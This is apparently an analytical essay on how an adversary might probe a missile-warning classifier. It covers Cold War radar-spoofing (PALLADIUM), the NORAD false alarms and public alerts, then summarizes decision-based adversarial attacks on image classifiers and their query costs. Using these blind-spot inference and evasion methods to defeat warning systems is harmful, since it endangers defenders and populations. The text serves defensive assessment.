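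Poteat's team could measure a Soviet radar's transmitted power and antenna pattern by listening to its signals. *Engineering in the CIA* describes a cargo plane with concealed antennas that flew the air corridors to Berlin, within sight of Soviet radars in East Germany. To find the early warning radars deep inside the Soviet Union, which the Americans code-named Tall King, the team pointed a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey at the moon and picked up the radars' reflected signals. The engineers also asked the CIA's spies to steal a brick from an East German factory, because the same kind of brick appeared in a photograph of a Tall King and gave them a scale for its antenna.

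These measurements showed that Soviet coverage at low altitude was far better than analysts had thought, and Strategic Air Command changed its wartime plans so that its bombers would fly much lower.

The team also used a real aircraft to test whether Tall King could determine altitude as well as direction and distance. An RB-47 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan abruptly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back, and a nearby National Security Agency (NSA) listening post heard the Soviets report the change. The intercept showed that the Soviet network had noticed the change. Poteat treats it as proof that Tall King could measure altitude, but another radar in the area might have supplied that information.

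The CIA built PALLADIUM, which created false aircraft on Soviet radar screens, to measure the faintest echo that Soviet crews could see. Intercepting the radar's transmissions could not reveal this, because a receiver gives off no signal showing what it has picked up. PALLADIUM received the radar's pulse, held it briefly and sent it back. Each extra microsecond of delay made the false aircraft appear 150 meters farther away, and engineers could make it appear to fly at a chosen speed by changing the delay smoothly. Because they already knew the radar's power and antenna pattern, they could simulate any radar cross section, from that of a large aircraft down to that of a nearly invisible one.

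To find out which ghosts the Soviets had seen, the engineers turned to the NSA, which could monitor in real time certain communications links on which Soviet crews reported what they were tracking. Every PALLADIUM operation therefore included an NSA team alongside the CIA team and a military support unit. The teams worked from ground bases, ships and submarines around the world. The smallest ghost that the Soviets reported measured the radar's sensitivity and the operator's skill together.

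The best-known operation took place during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and targeted the radar that guided the SA-2, the antiaircraft missile that the Soviets had brought to Cuba. A destroyer carrying the PALLADIUM equipment lay off the coast near Havana and created a false radar image of an American fighter approaching from Key West. The plan was for the early warning radar to track the false aircraft and for the missile crews to switch on their own radar in response. Meanwhile, a submarine in Havana Bay was to surface just long enough to release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the false aircraft's path. Russian and Spanish linguists on the destroyer would listen for reports of the spheres, and the smallest sphere the radar operators mentioned would correspond to the smallest aircraft they could detect.

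The Cubans sent fighters after the false radar target, and the engineers kept it just ahead of them. When the linguists heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the team switched the false target off.

Poteat recalls the episode as entertainment, but it is also a reason for caution about human reports, because the pilot reported seeing a nonexistent aircraft after radar had led him to expect one. In August 1964, the American destroyer *Maddox* similarly reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, based on radar and sonar alone. The White House asked whether someone could have faked the radar contacts, as PALLADIUM did, and Poteat had about an hour to answer. Without the weather data he had asked for, he accepted the radar operator's word that there were boats. He later learned of thunderstorms and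 rough seas that night and concluded that there had been no boats. An adversary can learn from human reports what the defenders believed, but that may differ from what their sensors or software detected.

PALLADIUM showed that, contrary to its designers' hopes, OXCART would be seen and tracked by Soviet radars as soon as it came over the horizon. The results also gave designers a target for later aircraft, which could fly through the Soviet radar beams undetected if their radar cross section was small enough. Poteat wrote in 1999 that the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft eventually met those goals.

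Much of this account comes from the man who ran the project. The later memoir repeats large parts of the earlier article, so it doesn't independently confirm it, and neither gives the cross sections that the CIA measured. The claim about stealth aircraft is especially hard to check. But the basic method is physically sound, and the result is unlikely to be a boast because it reflects badly on OXCART.

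PALLADIUM is the closest historical precedent for querying a hidden classifier. The CIA chose an input with known properties, presented it to a system it could not see inside, and recorded whether the system reported a target. In machine learning, an attack that uses only the model's final label, not a score, is called a decision-based attack. The ghost aircraft tested the whole chain from antenna to operator, as an adversary would have to do with a warning model in service.

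### Where a warning model differs from a radar network

The Cold War collectors depended heavily on radar transmissions. Kroger's *ELINT*, a declassified CIA article, gives an early example of how much a transmission can reveal. German bombers used an electronic aid to hit London in the dark until the British intercepted and analyzed its signals. Equipment that transmits rarely is much harder to study. Soohoo's *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned* gives the example of newer versions of the SA-2, for which collectors had to wait for faint signals from occasional maintenance tests.

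An infrared warning satellite is even harder to study because it detects heat without transmitting anything toward the missile. An adversary can track the satellite's orbit and work out which part of the Earth it could see, but cannot measure the sensor's sensitivity by flying past with a receiver, as a ferret crew could measure a radar's power. The warning network's ground radars do transmit, so dual phenomenology combines a type of sensor that an adversary can study from a distance with one that it mostly can't.

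PALLADIUM's results were also unusually easy to generalize. Under the same conditions, a larger echo is at least as easy to see as a smaller one, so once the CIA knew the smallest ghost that operators reported, it could expect them to miss anything smaller. It could use the radar equation to convert that result to other distances. But a trained classifier weighs several measurements together, so an adversary that saw it miss one dim, slow rocket could not be sure that it would miss a dimmer one. The adversary would need more probes to learn whether the miss was part of a reliable blind spot.

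Most of the flights tested what the sensors could detect, but a warning model's blind spots lie in how it labels those detections. The Cold War record contains only hints of how an outsider might study that step. The CIA listened from a Baltic island to Hen House, a huge Soviet radar that tracked satellites and aircraft. Poteat recalls that when the Americans delayed the launch of a reconnaissance satellite from California, the radar would switch off, then come back on the instant the rocket lifted off. The CIA concluded from this timing that Soviet spies were tipping off the radar's crew, but it still didn't know how the crew judged what they saw.

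An adversary watching a missile warning system would have trouble telling which part of it had reacted. If commanders responded to a test launch, the warning model might have recognized the plume, or it might have classified it as something else and a radar or an analyst caught the missile later. The RB-47's change of altitude left the same ambiguity, even though that test involved far fewer sources of information.

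The CIA could learn from its ghosts only because the NSA was listening to the operators. If the team had heard nothing, it could not have told whether the operators had missed a ghost or tracked it in silence. That capability took years to build. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995), an internal NSA history, describes a signals intelligence system that by 1960 had spent eight years preparing to warn of and support total nuclear war. An adversary of a modern warning model would need comparable access, perhaps to an internal network, because the model's label may pass only from one computer to another, and crews may never discuss a launch that the model has labeled harmless.

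Probing was also easier in the 1960s. PALLADIUM could produce false targets of many sizes from one ship because a radar detects objects by the echoes of its own pulse, and the CIA could send it a copy of that pulse. By contrast, the most dependable way to present an infrared satellite with a plume is to launch a rocket.

The defender learns from that launch too. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, resisted flying his newer aircraft where the Soviets might observe them because, Farquhar explains, he did not want to reveal their strengths and weaknesses. A state that launches an unusual missile to test a warning model takes the same risk. The defender's satellites will probably record the plume even if the model mislabels it, so the defender could add the launch to the training data, as it could with a recognized decoy.

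## Listing what outsiders can see of a warning system's reactions

An adversary without the NSA's access to the crews' own reports has to rely on observable reactions, which are visible signs of what the warning system concluded, such as an alert, a statement or a change of military posture. An assessor can list these reactions without knowing how the warning model works, because most of them come from the people and institutions around the model.

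For each kind of reaction, the assessor should ask how soon an adversary would see it, how far the adversary could trust it, and how much of the classification it reveals. Some reactions show only that sensors detected something, while others show that crews thought it might be a threat. A few reveal the classification itself, such as the type of missile, the number of missiles or where they are expected to land.

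| Source | Delay | Reliability | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alerts | Minutes | Good evidence of what officials believed at that moment, though they may soon correct it | The area at risk, and any change in the predicted path |
| Official statements | Hours to months | Mixed, since officials omit facts and sometimes get them wrong | Anything from almost nothing to the exact cause of an error |
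| Aircraft and force movements | Minutes | Low without other evidence, since crews make the same movements in training | That someone thought a threat was possible |
| Intercepted communications | Seconds to minutes | High, if the adversary can read the messages | Possibly the full label and later corrections |
| Leaks | Days to decades | Mixed, since sources may know only part of the story | Often the cause and sequence of events, with gaps |

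### What Moscow learned of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms

On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, shows how little of this was visible from outside. Outsiders could have seen ten fighters take off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him, but they could not have known that Colonel William Odom was telephoning his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report first 250 and then 2,200 incoming missiles.

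The story leaked, and American newspapers reported it by November 11. Two days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a protest from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. (Some American records date the delivery to November 14, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) reported it to President Carter on the evening of the 13th.) Brezhnev cited "reports" that American systems had signaled an attack and put forces on alert, and he knew that Washington was blaming a computer. He also complained that nobody had told Carter, the defense secretary or any other responsible official about the alert.

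Brezhnev was probably relying on the press, because this last complaint repeated a mistake from *The New York Times*. The newspaper's sources had said the warning was not urgent enough to notify top officials, which was misleading because Odom had called Brzezinski. However, a government that had intercepted American communications would hardly admit it in a diplomatic protest, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already detected the alarm.

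Official channels added little. The American reply, delivered on December 4, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a secret telegram to the US mission at NATO and the alliance's capitals, gave allies a fuller account. According to the telegram, all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes, and a few air defense aircraft had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no earlier alert. A Soviet spy who obtained the telegram would have learned how quickly the crews caught the error, but would have been misled about why the fighters took off.

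U.S. officials could not tell from the protest what the Soviets knew. After the Soviet news agency TASS took up the same theme, Odom argued in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that the message opened a propaganda campaign. NATO was about to decide on deploying new missiles in Europe, so the Soviets had a reason to publicize the incident whether or not it alarmed them.

The false alarms of June 1980 produced more visible activity. *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the first one nearly minute by minute. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later showed more. The duty controller sent the alert bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD had detected nothing. A faulty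 chip in its communications equipment was replacing some of the zeros in routine messages with twos, so the messages reported missiles that did not exist. On June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the fault recurred and the crews started their engines again.

During the first alarm, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The crew was following a procedure that had already begun, so an observer would have been wrong to conclude from the flight that the Americans still believed they were under attack.

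*The Washington Post* reported the June 3 false alarm three days later. On June 18 *The New York Times* added that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert, though its reporters did not know that the president's airborne command post had taxied into position. By then the Soviet foreign minister had raised the alerts with the American ambassador in Moscow, and the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, had asked the new secretary of state about them. There were three false alerts in ten days, but the public learned promptly of only two. The other, a smaller one on May 28, stayed out of the public record until the National Security Archive published documents on it in 2012.

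The last and most informative source was the senators' report, published in October 1980, four months after the events. The senators explained that crews had recognized the data as false because the sensors themselves had detected nothing, the number of missiles changed in no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. They also disclosed a change in procedure. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, he was first to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

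Hart and Goldwater also mentioned that the satellites triggered the warning process by comparing infrared signatures with those previously observed from Soviet missiles. This may have been more useful to an adversary looking for blind spots than seeing every aircraft movement that summer, because it implied that recognition depended on resemblance to past launches. The senators did not say how close the match had to be.

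### Reactions to real objects

Both alarms began in NORAD's computers, so they showed how Americans responded to a warning but not how the sensors classified real events. Two other incidents from the same period are closer to what an adversary might learn by probing the system.

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it, with high confidence, as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer had considered starting a conference call that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, and technically should have done so. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use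 the four or five minutes that remained.

In this case, a sensor labeled a harmless object as a missile, the kind of mistake an adversary would like to know about. But outsiders heard little of it. Hart and Goldwater mentioned it in one sentence a year later, and the government did not declassify Odom's memo until 2013.

The second incident began with a real Soviet launch on the evening of March 14, 1980, Washington time, when Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Launches from there were common, but this time the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down, covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, officers convened a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command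 post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once the officers had determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. The senators counted four missiles, two more than Odom.

The Soviets knew when they had launched. Someone watching the airborne command post's base could have matched the aircraft's movement to that time and concluded that the Americans had detected the launch and briefly taken it for a threat. No public evidence shows that anyone did this, or that the Soviets meant the launch as a test. Even with a perfect match, the Soviets could have learned what was unusual about the track only by comparing it with those of many earlier launches that drew no such reaction.

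Movements are also weak evidence because crews practice them. Nuño and Standley explained in War on the Rocks that American nuclear command units train by actually launching their aircraft without notice. A command aircraft that takes off just after a foreign missile test may be responding to the test or starting an exercise, and an observer would need to see the same timing several times before relying on it.

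### The West Coast ground stop of January 2022

On January 10, 2022, Pacific time, North Korea tested a missile carrying a maneuverable vehicle. At about the same time, air traffic controllers on the American West Coast told pilots to stay on the ground and briefly diverted some planes in flight. Controllers could not explain why, and some wrongly called it a national ground stop. Anyone with a suitable radio could have heard these exchanges, and recordings soon circulated.

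The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, waited about 20 hours to make a statement. It said only that it had paused departures as a precaution, and did not mention a missile. A day later, The War Zone's *Incoming North Korean Missile Warning Prompted FAA's Mysterious Air Traffic Halt* (2022) described messages that controllers had received at the time. NORAD had reportedly told them that a maneuvering vehicle launched by a North Korean missile would affect airspace from the Aleutian Islands to Los Angeles. The ground stop was in force by 2:32 p.m. Sixteen minutes later, NORAD said the vehicle had come down in the sea.

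*FAA Ground Stop Linked To North Korean Hypersonic Missile Test*, by Trimble and Broderick, made the same connection from an official notification that *Aviation Week* had obtained. *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US*, by Lillis, Starr and Liebermann, cited two sources who told CNN that initial readings had shown a possible threat to the Aleutians or the California coast. NORAD and US Northern Command dismissed those readings within minutes.

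*US grounded some planes on West Coast as 'precaution'* (Liebermann, Muntean and Starr, 2022) quotes both NORAD's denial that it had issued a warning and an American official who said that the ground stop had followed a NORAD alert of the launch. The accounts are compatible if NORAD passed on preliminary data and the FAA decided on its own what to do, as The War Zone suggests. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, came close to confirming this when he told reporters that some early decisions "probably didn't need to get made".

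North Korea could therefore have learned how the Americans reacted by waiting two days and reading freely available reports. The Americans had detected the launch within minutes, at first overestimated how far the weapon might travel, and corrected the estimate in about a quarter of an hour. The leaked label also described the payload as maneuverable, so if the wording was accurate, someone had recognized that capability.

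But the wording may have been inaccurate. The all-clear placed the splashdown far east of Japan, although the vehicle came down to the west. The mistake could have come from NORAD's tracking or from someone relaying the message, and a reader of the leak could not tell which. The War Zone also reported that, minutes before the ground stop, NORAD had asked the FAA to clear the airspace near Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, where a few missile interceptors are based. The publication assumed this was to prepare for a possible interception, but no official confirmed it.

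In this case, as in March 1980, an early prediction included North America, and a few minutes of further tracking ruled it out. Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, told CNN that such mistakes are common while a missile's engine is still firing, because sensors may detect that the missile is climbing but not in which direction. An adversary that collected these cases would learn mostly about the limits of early trajectory estimates, and much less about which plumes a warning model fails to recognize.

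### Messages inside the network

An adversary that could read the warning network's own messages would not have to infer the label from movements and leaks. Hayes quotes the format for theater warning voice reports from SI 534-16, the 2011 American instruction on warning procedure. For every ballistic missile launch, the detecting unit opens a voice conference and reports whether there were one or more launches, the nearest country to the launch point and, where commanders require it, the areas at risk. If the report is false, the unit must immediately send a cancellation message and also cancel the report by voice. If the report gave the wrong missile type, the unit must send an update.

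An adversary listening to the warning circuits would receive both the system's first answer and its correction, although the answer would combine the software's output with the operator's judgment. No public evidence shows that any state can listen, and the circuits are presumably encrypted. Adversaries therefore probably lack this source, but it would be very damaging if one had it.

An eavesdropper who could not read messages might still count them. In 1980 NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts so that they could check that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater don't describe this as a security measure, but it gave the Americans some protection, because a real warning would have been hard to pick out from the constant traffic.

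### Alerts and statements meant for the public

Some governments deliberately publish their conclusions. Japan's J-Alert system sends warnings to phones, loudspeakers and broadcasters in areas that a missile may hit or cross. On October 4, 2022, the government warned Hokkaido and Aomori of a North Korean missile that flew over Japan. It also mistakenly warned some of Tokyo's outlying islands. On November 3, it warned three prefectures and then announced that a missile had crossed the country. Later that morning the defense minister corrected this, saying the missile had disappeared over the Sea of Japan. On April 13, 2023, when North Korea flew its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, the government told people in Hokkaido to take shelter. It withdrew the warning about 20 minutes later.

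North Korea knows where each missile really went, so it can compare the true path with the one Japan predicted. This is about as close as public information comes to letting an adversary query a warning system, and it requires only a launch that North Korea wanted to make anyway. But the comparison mainly reveals how well Japan tracks missiles. North Korea could also easily misread the absence of an alert, because Japan issues one only if it expects the missile to hit or cross its territory.

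After a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early February 2023, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that NORAD had failed to detect earlier balloons, which he called a "domain awareness gap". A few days later he explained that its radars filtered out slow objects to reduce clutter, and that NORAD had adjusted these filters, known as velocity gates, to detect smaller and slower targets. He had in effect publicly described a blind spot, its cause and its repair, though he did not give the filters' speed settings.

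After the repair, anyone could also follow apparent false alarms on the news. American fighters shot down three more objects between February 10 and 12, and President Biden said on February 16 that they were most likely harmless balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Officials acknowledged that closer scrutiny of the airspace might partly explain why NORAD was finding more objects. The official statements show that public pressure after a failure can lead a commander to explain within days what an adversary might otherwise have spent years trying to find out. They concerned air defense radars with adjustable filters, so they revealed nothing directly about missile warning or about a trained model.

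### What attackers see in wartime

An attacker at war can use satellite images, videos and news reports to see where its missiles land. In April 2024, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. That October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, leaving out the slow drones and cruise missiles, and dozens hit the Nevatim air base. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran varied its launch sites, timing and types of missile. *The Wall Street Journal* reported afterward that the share of missiles getting through rose from 8 percent in the first half of the war to 16 percent in the second.

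Russia seems to have adapted in a similar way. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Officials attributed the fall to changes that made the missiles dive steeply or maneuver near the end of their flight. Russia had plenty of feedback, since it attacked often and could compare the damage with the interception counts that Ukraine's air force publishes.

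Neither case proves that the attacker learned from what it saw. Israel may have been saving interceptors in the second half of the war, and a month of Ukrainian data covers a limited number of missiles. Both defenders also had reasons to shape the figures they released. Still, militaries that could see their results probably used them.

These reports concern interception, however. Israel and Ukraine generally knew that the missiles were coming and failed to stop some of them, so an attacker learns little about warning from a crater. An attacker learns much more from a hit when no siren has sounded. On July 19, 2024, a drone launched by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv without an alarm. The Israeli military soon announced that its sensors had detected the drone but that, through human error, nobody had classified it as a threat. The Houthis could see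 that the attack had got through, and they could read in the official statement which step had failed.

A state planning a surprise nuclear attack could not use its first salvo to learn how the warning system reacts, because it would be too late to change the plan by the time it saw the impacts. It might learn something from a conventional war beforehand. The infrared satellites that the United States uses for strategic warning also report to allies, as Hayes notes, so sirens in an allied city may partly reflect what those satellites detected. The attacker would still have to account for local radars and each country's rules about when to sound an alarm.

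### What silence shows

Most launches draw no visible reaction. According to a White House memo from around January 1978, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the warning system recorded launches by the United States, the Soviet Union and others almost every day. An adversary that probes a warning system will therefore usually see no reaction and has to decide what that means.

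Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system always misses a certain kind of launch, and that the defender reacts visibly to half of the launches it detects and none of those it misses. The adversary launches one missile and sees no reaction. In 100 such situations, the system would miss the launch in ten and detect it in 90, and the defender would show no reaction in 45 of those 90. Ten of the 55 cases without a reaction are misses, so the adversary's estimate of the chance of a blind spot should rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

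For any number of silent probes, the formula is:

P = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − v)ⁿ)

Here m is the chance of a miss before any probing, v is the share of detections that produce a visible reaction, and n is the number of probes, none of which drew a visible reaction. If m is 0.1 and v is 0.5, five independent probes with no visible reaction raise the chance of a miss to 78 percent. If the defender never reacts visibly, v is zero and the chance stays at 10 percent however often the adversary probes.

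The result depends heavily on the assumption that reactions to different launches are independent. Suppose instead that the defender has a secret policy of either always or never reacting to this kind of launch, and the adversary thinks the two equally likely. The chance of a visible reaction to a single detected launch is still one half. But silences after the first provide no further evidence of a blind spot, because a defender with a policy of silence would stay silent every time. The chance of a blind spot therefore stays at 18 percent, while an adversary that wrongly assumed independence would put it at 78 percent.

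One-half is also a generous guess for v. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that American crews called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the same period there were four threat assessment conferences, the stage at which command aircraft might start to move, and sensor detections prompted only two of them. Two out of 147 is 1.4 percent. At that rate, five silent probes would raise the chance of a blind spot from 10 percent to 10.6 percent, which would hardly justify launching the rockets. The estimate is rough because a conference isn't itself visible and bomber crews could be sent to their aircraft without one.

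A missing announcement is much stronger evidence of a miss where officials announce nearly every launch they detect. South Korea's military and Japan's Defense Ministry usually report North Korean ballistic missile launches within minutes. If they announced 95 percent of the launches they detected, the lack of an announcement would raise the chance that they had missed a launch from 10 percent to 69 percent. Before using such a figure, an adversary would have to be sure that officials had not withheld the announcement on purpose.

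## Counting the probes an attack would need

Even if an adversary could reliably learn the warning model's label after every launch, it would need many launches to find and confirm a blind spot. Researchers have counted the probes needed to attack image classifiers, where an attacker can submit a picture, read the label and immediately try again. The number of probes an attacker can make is its query budget. Published attacks on image classifiers often succeed with a few hundred queries, but a state may test its long-range missiles only a few times a year.

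### Finding a boundary from labels alone

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only labels. Most small changes to an image leave the label the same, so most queries don't show whether a change helped. The label changes only at the boundary between two classes, so the attacker searches mostly there.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mislabel a photo of a dog while changing the photo as little as possible. The attacker starts with a picture that the model labels as something else, such as a cat, and mixes the two equally. If the model labels the mixture "cat", the attacker adds more of the dog, and if it labels it "dog", more of the cat. Each query halves the range of mixtures in which the boundary between the two labels can lie. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

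At that point the mixture usually still looks partly like a cat, so the attacker searches for another point on the boundary that is closer to the dog. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, treated this as a search for the direction θ with the smallest value of:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

Here x is the dog picture, y is its correct label, f gives the model's label for any picture, and λ is the distance moved in direction θ. The label changes abruptly, but the distance to the boundary usually changes gradually with direction. An attacker can therefore measure the distance in the current direction and several nearby ones, work out which way to turn, and repeat.

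Each of those measurements takes several queries. HopSkipJump, an attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, needs only one query for each direction it tries. From a point on the boundary, the attacker takes a small step in each of n random directions uᵢ and records sᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average, (1/n) Σ sᵢuᵢ, points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the correct class. The attacker moves in that direction, finds the boundary again by binary search between the new point and the original picture, and repeats the process.

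### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. It takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original picture. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr say in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that it needs over 100,000 queries to produce reliably small changes.

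Cheng and colleagues compared their method with the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, a large public collection of photos. They measured the change to each picture by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. With roughly 125,000 queries per picture, the Boundary Attack reached an average distance of 5.98 and their method reached 4.71. An attacker with full access to the model needed only 1.94.

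Debenedetti and colleagues got a different ranking when they set an easier goal, a median distance of 10 on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack reached it with 4,555 queries, Cheng's method with 9,731 and HopSkipJump with 1,752. A query count therefore means little unless we also know how large a change the attacker was allowed to make.

Later researchers fixed the size of the change and the query budget, then reported the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) explains that an attack counts as a failure if the attacker finds no valid input within the budget.

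In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Shukla, Sahu and colleagues limited each attack to 1,000 queries. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, too many to explore separately, so they searched for changes on a coarse grid with at most 972 values and enlarged the result to full size. They chose each query using Bayesian optimization, which keeps a running statistical estimate of which changes might work and avoids those close to earlier failures. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 67 percent of pictures against ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and on 44 and 78 percent against two others. Successful attacks on ResNet50 took 46 queries on average.

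That average leaves out the failed attacks, each of which used the whole query budget. Including them raises it to about 356 queries per picture. The attacker also has to start again for each new picture, so these counts don't measure how many queries it would take to find a single attack that works on every picture.

*DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) saves queries by first checking whether a new direction beats the current best by a chosen margin. This check takes one query, while measuring the distance to the boundary in a new direction generally takes four to eight. With 1,000 queries, the attack reached an average L2 distance of 8.15 on ImageNet, compared with 10.70 for HopSkipJump and 34.22 for the Boundary Attack. SurFree, an older attack, did better at 6.73, but an attacker with full access needed only 0.45.

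Rossi also attacked six types of model that classify tumors from 30 numerical measurements. With 500 queries, his attack found smaller changes than HopSkipJump did against all six. A warning model that uses speed, altitude and brightness may resemble these models more than it resembles an image classifier. An attacker would have fewer values to search, but physics may prevent a missile designer from changing one without changing others.

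In 2024 two groups reported high success rates with few queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) also compared directions without measuring exact distances. It fooled six ImageNet models on about 90 percent of pictures within 1,000 queries, again changing each pixel value by at most 0.05.

In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used a surrogate detector to suggest directions for changing the image, and used queries to check and correct them. They limited the L2 norm of the change to 10 percent of the image's L2 norm. The table gives their success rates against three standard image classifiers.

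| Target model and images | Method | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 60.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | With surrogate | 38.4% | 52.1% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | With surrogate | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 5.2% | 24.6% |
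| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | With surrogate | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% |

The surrogate helps most when the attacker can make the fewest probes, which is the case that matters for missile tests. But Park and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a surrogate that closely imitated the target, and used ready-made models trained on the same public collections. A foreign state would have no surrogate that closely matched a secret warning model.

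They also attacked a version of ResNet-18 trained on deliberately altered images, a defense known as adversarial training. Success at 1,000 queries fell to 22.5 percent with a surrogate, barely above HopSkipJump's 22.1 percent. The defense also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 93 percent to 67 percent.

### Steering toward a chosen label in 2025 and 2026

These success rates count any wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular one, such as "space launch", needs a targeted attack, which usually takes more queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) introduced the Targeted Edge-Informed Attack, which starts with a picture that already has the desired label and makes it look more like another picture. For example, it might start with a bee-eater and make it look more like a spoonbill (both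 birds). The attacker changes the smooth areas first and preserves the edges, which makes the label more likely to stay the same because classifiers rely heavily on edges.

They tested 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures on four models. Their attack needed an average of 251 queries to remove 60 percent of the distance between the two pictures, compared with 845 for the next best method. They counted this reduction as success, but 40 percent of the original distance remains, so the result can still be a visible mixture of the two pictures. Against ResNet50, the attack switched to an older method once progress slowed, and the median L2 distance was 41.1 after 1,000 queries, 18.3 after 5,000 and 4.0 after 20,000. The loosest L2 limit that Shukla and colleagues allowed was 20, so a typical targeted attack still needs thousands of queries to meet it.

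Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, attribute much of this need for queries to the difficulty of finding any direction that leads to the chosen label. In one experiment, they tested whether a direction ever reached that label, however large the change. Directions taken from a random picture of another class reached it 21 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 percent on ImageNet, which has many more classes. Directions taken from a picture of the chosen class reached it 39 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. Their full attack, which tries a varied set of such directions, had a higher success rate than five earlier attacks at every query limit they tested, from 500 to 5,000.

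If a warning model had only two labels, "missile" and "not a missile", the attacker would avoid the extra work of aiming for a particular wrong label, since a missile could be mislabeled in only one way. With several labels, an attacker that wanted a specific one would benefit from having examples of it. A state with its own space program has plenty of space launches to study, though it can't be sure how the model labels them.

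Other recent research tries to make attacks work with fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate models to improve the estimate of the best direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports that its two attacks, one with surrogates and one without, use queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods. The number of queries needed will probably keep falling, but these gains come from experiments in which the attacker controls every pixel and gets an answer to every query.

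### When a detected probe costs more

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this understates the cost of attacking a security system. A social media site may let a user upload a thousand harmless photos, but suspend the account after a few banned ones. They call a query flagged if the model assigns it to the class that the attacker wants to avoid, and propose this measure of cost:

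cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number flagged, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged. In the ImageNet tests, the models flagged at least half the queries in every attack. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. The most efficient attack, RayS, had a different limit on how much it could change the image, about 0.03 per pixel value, and needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

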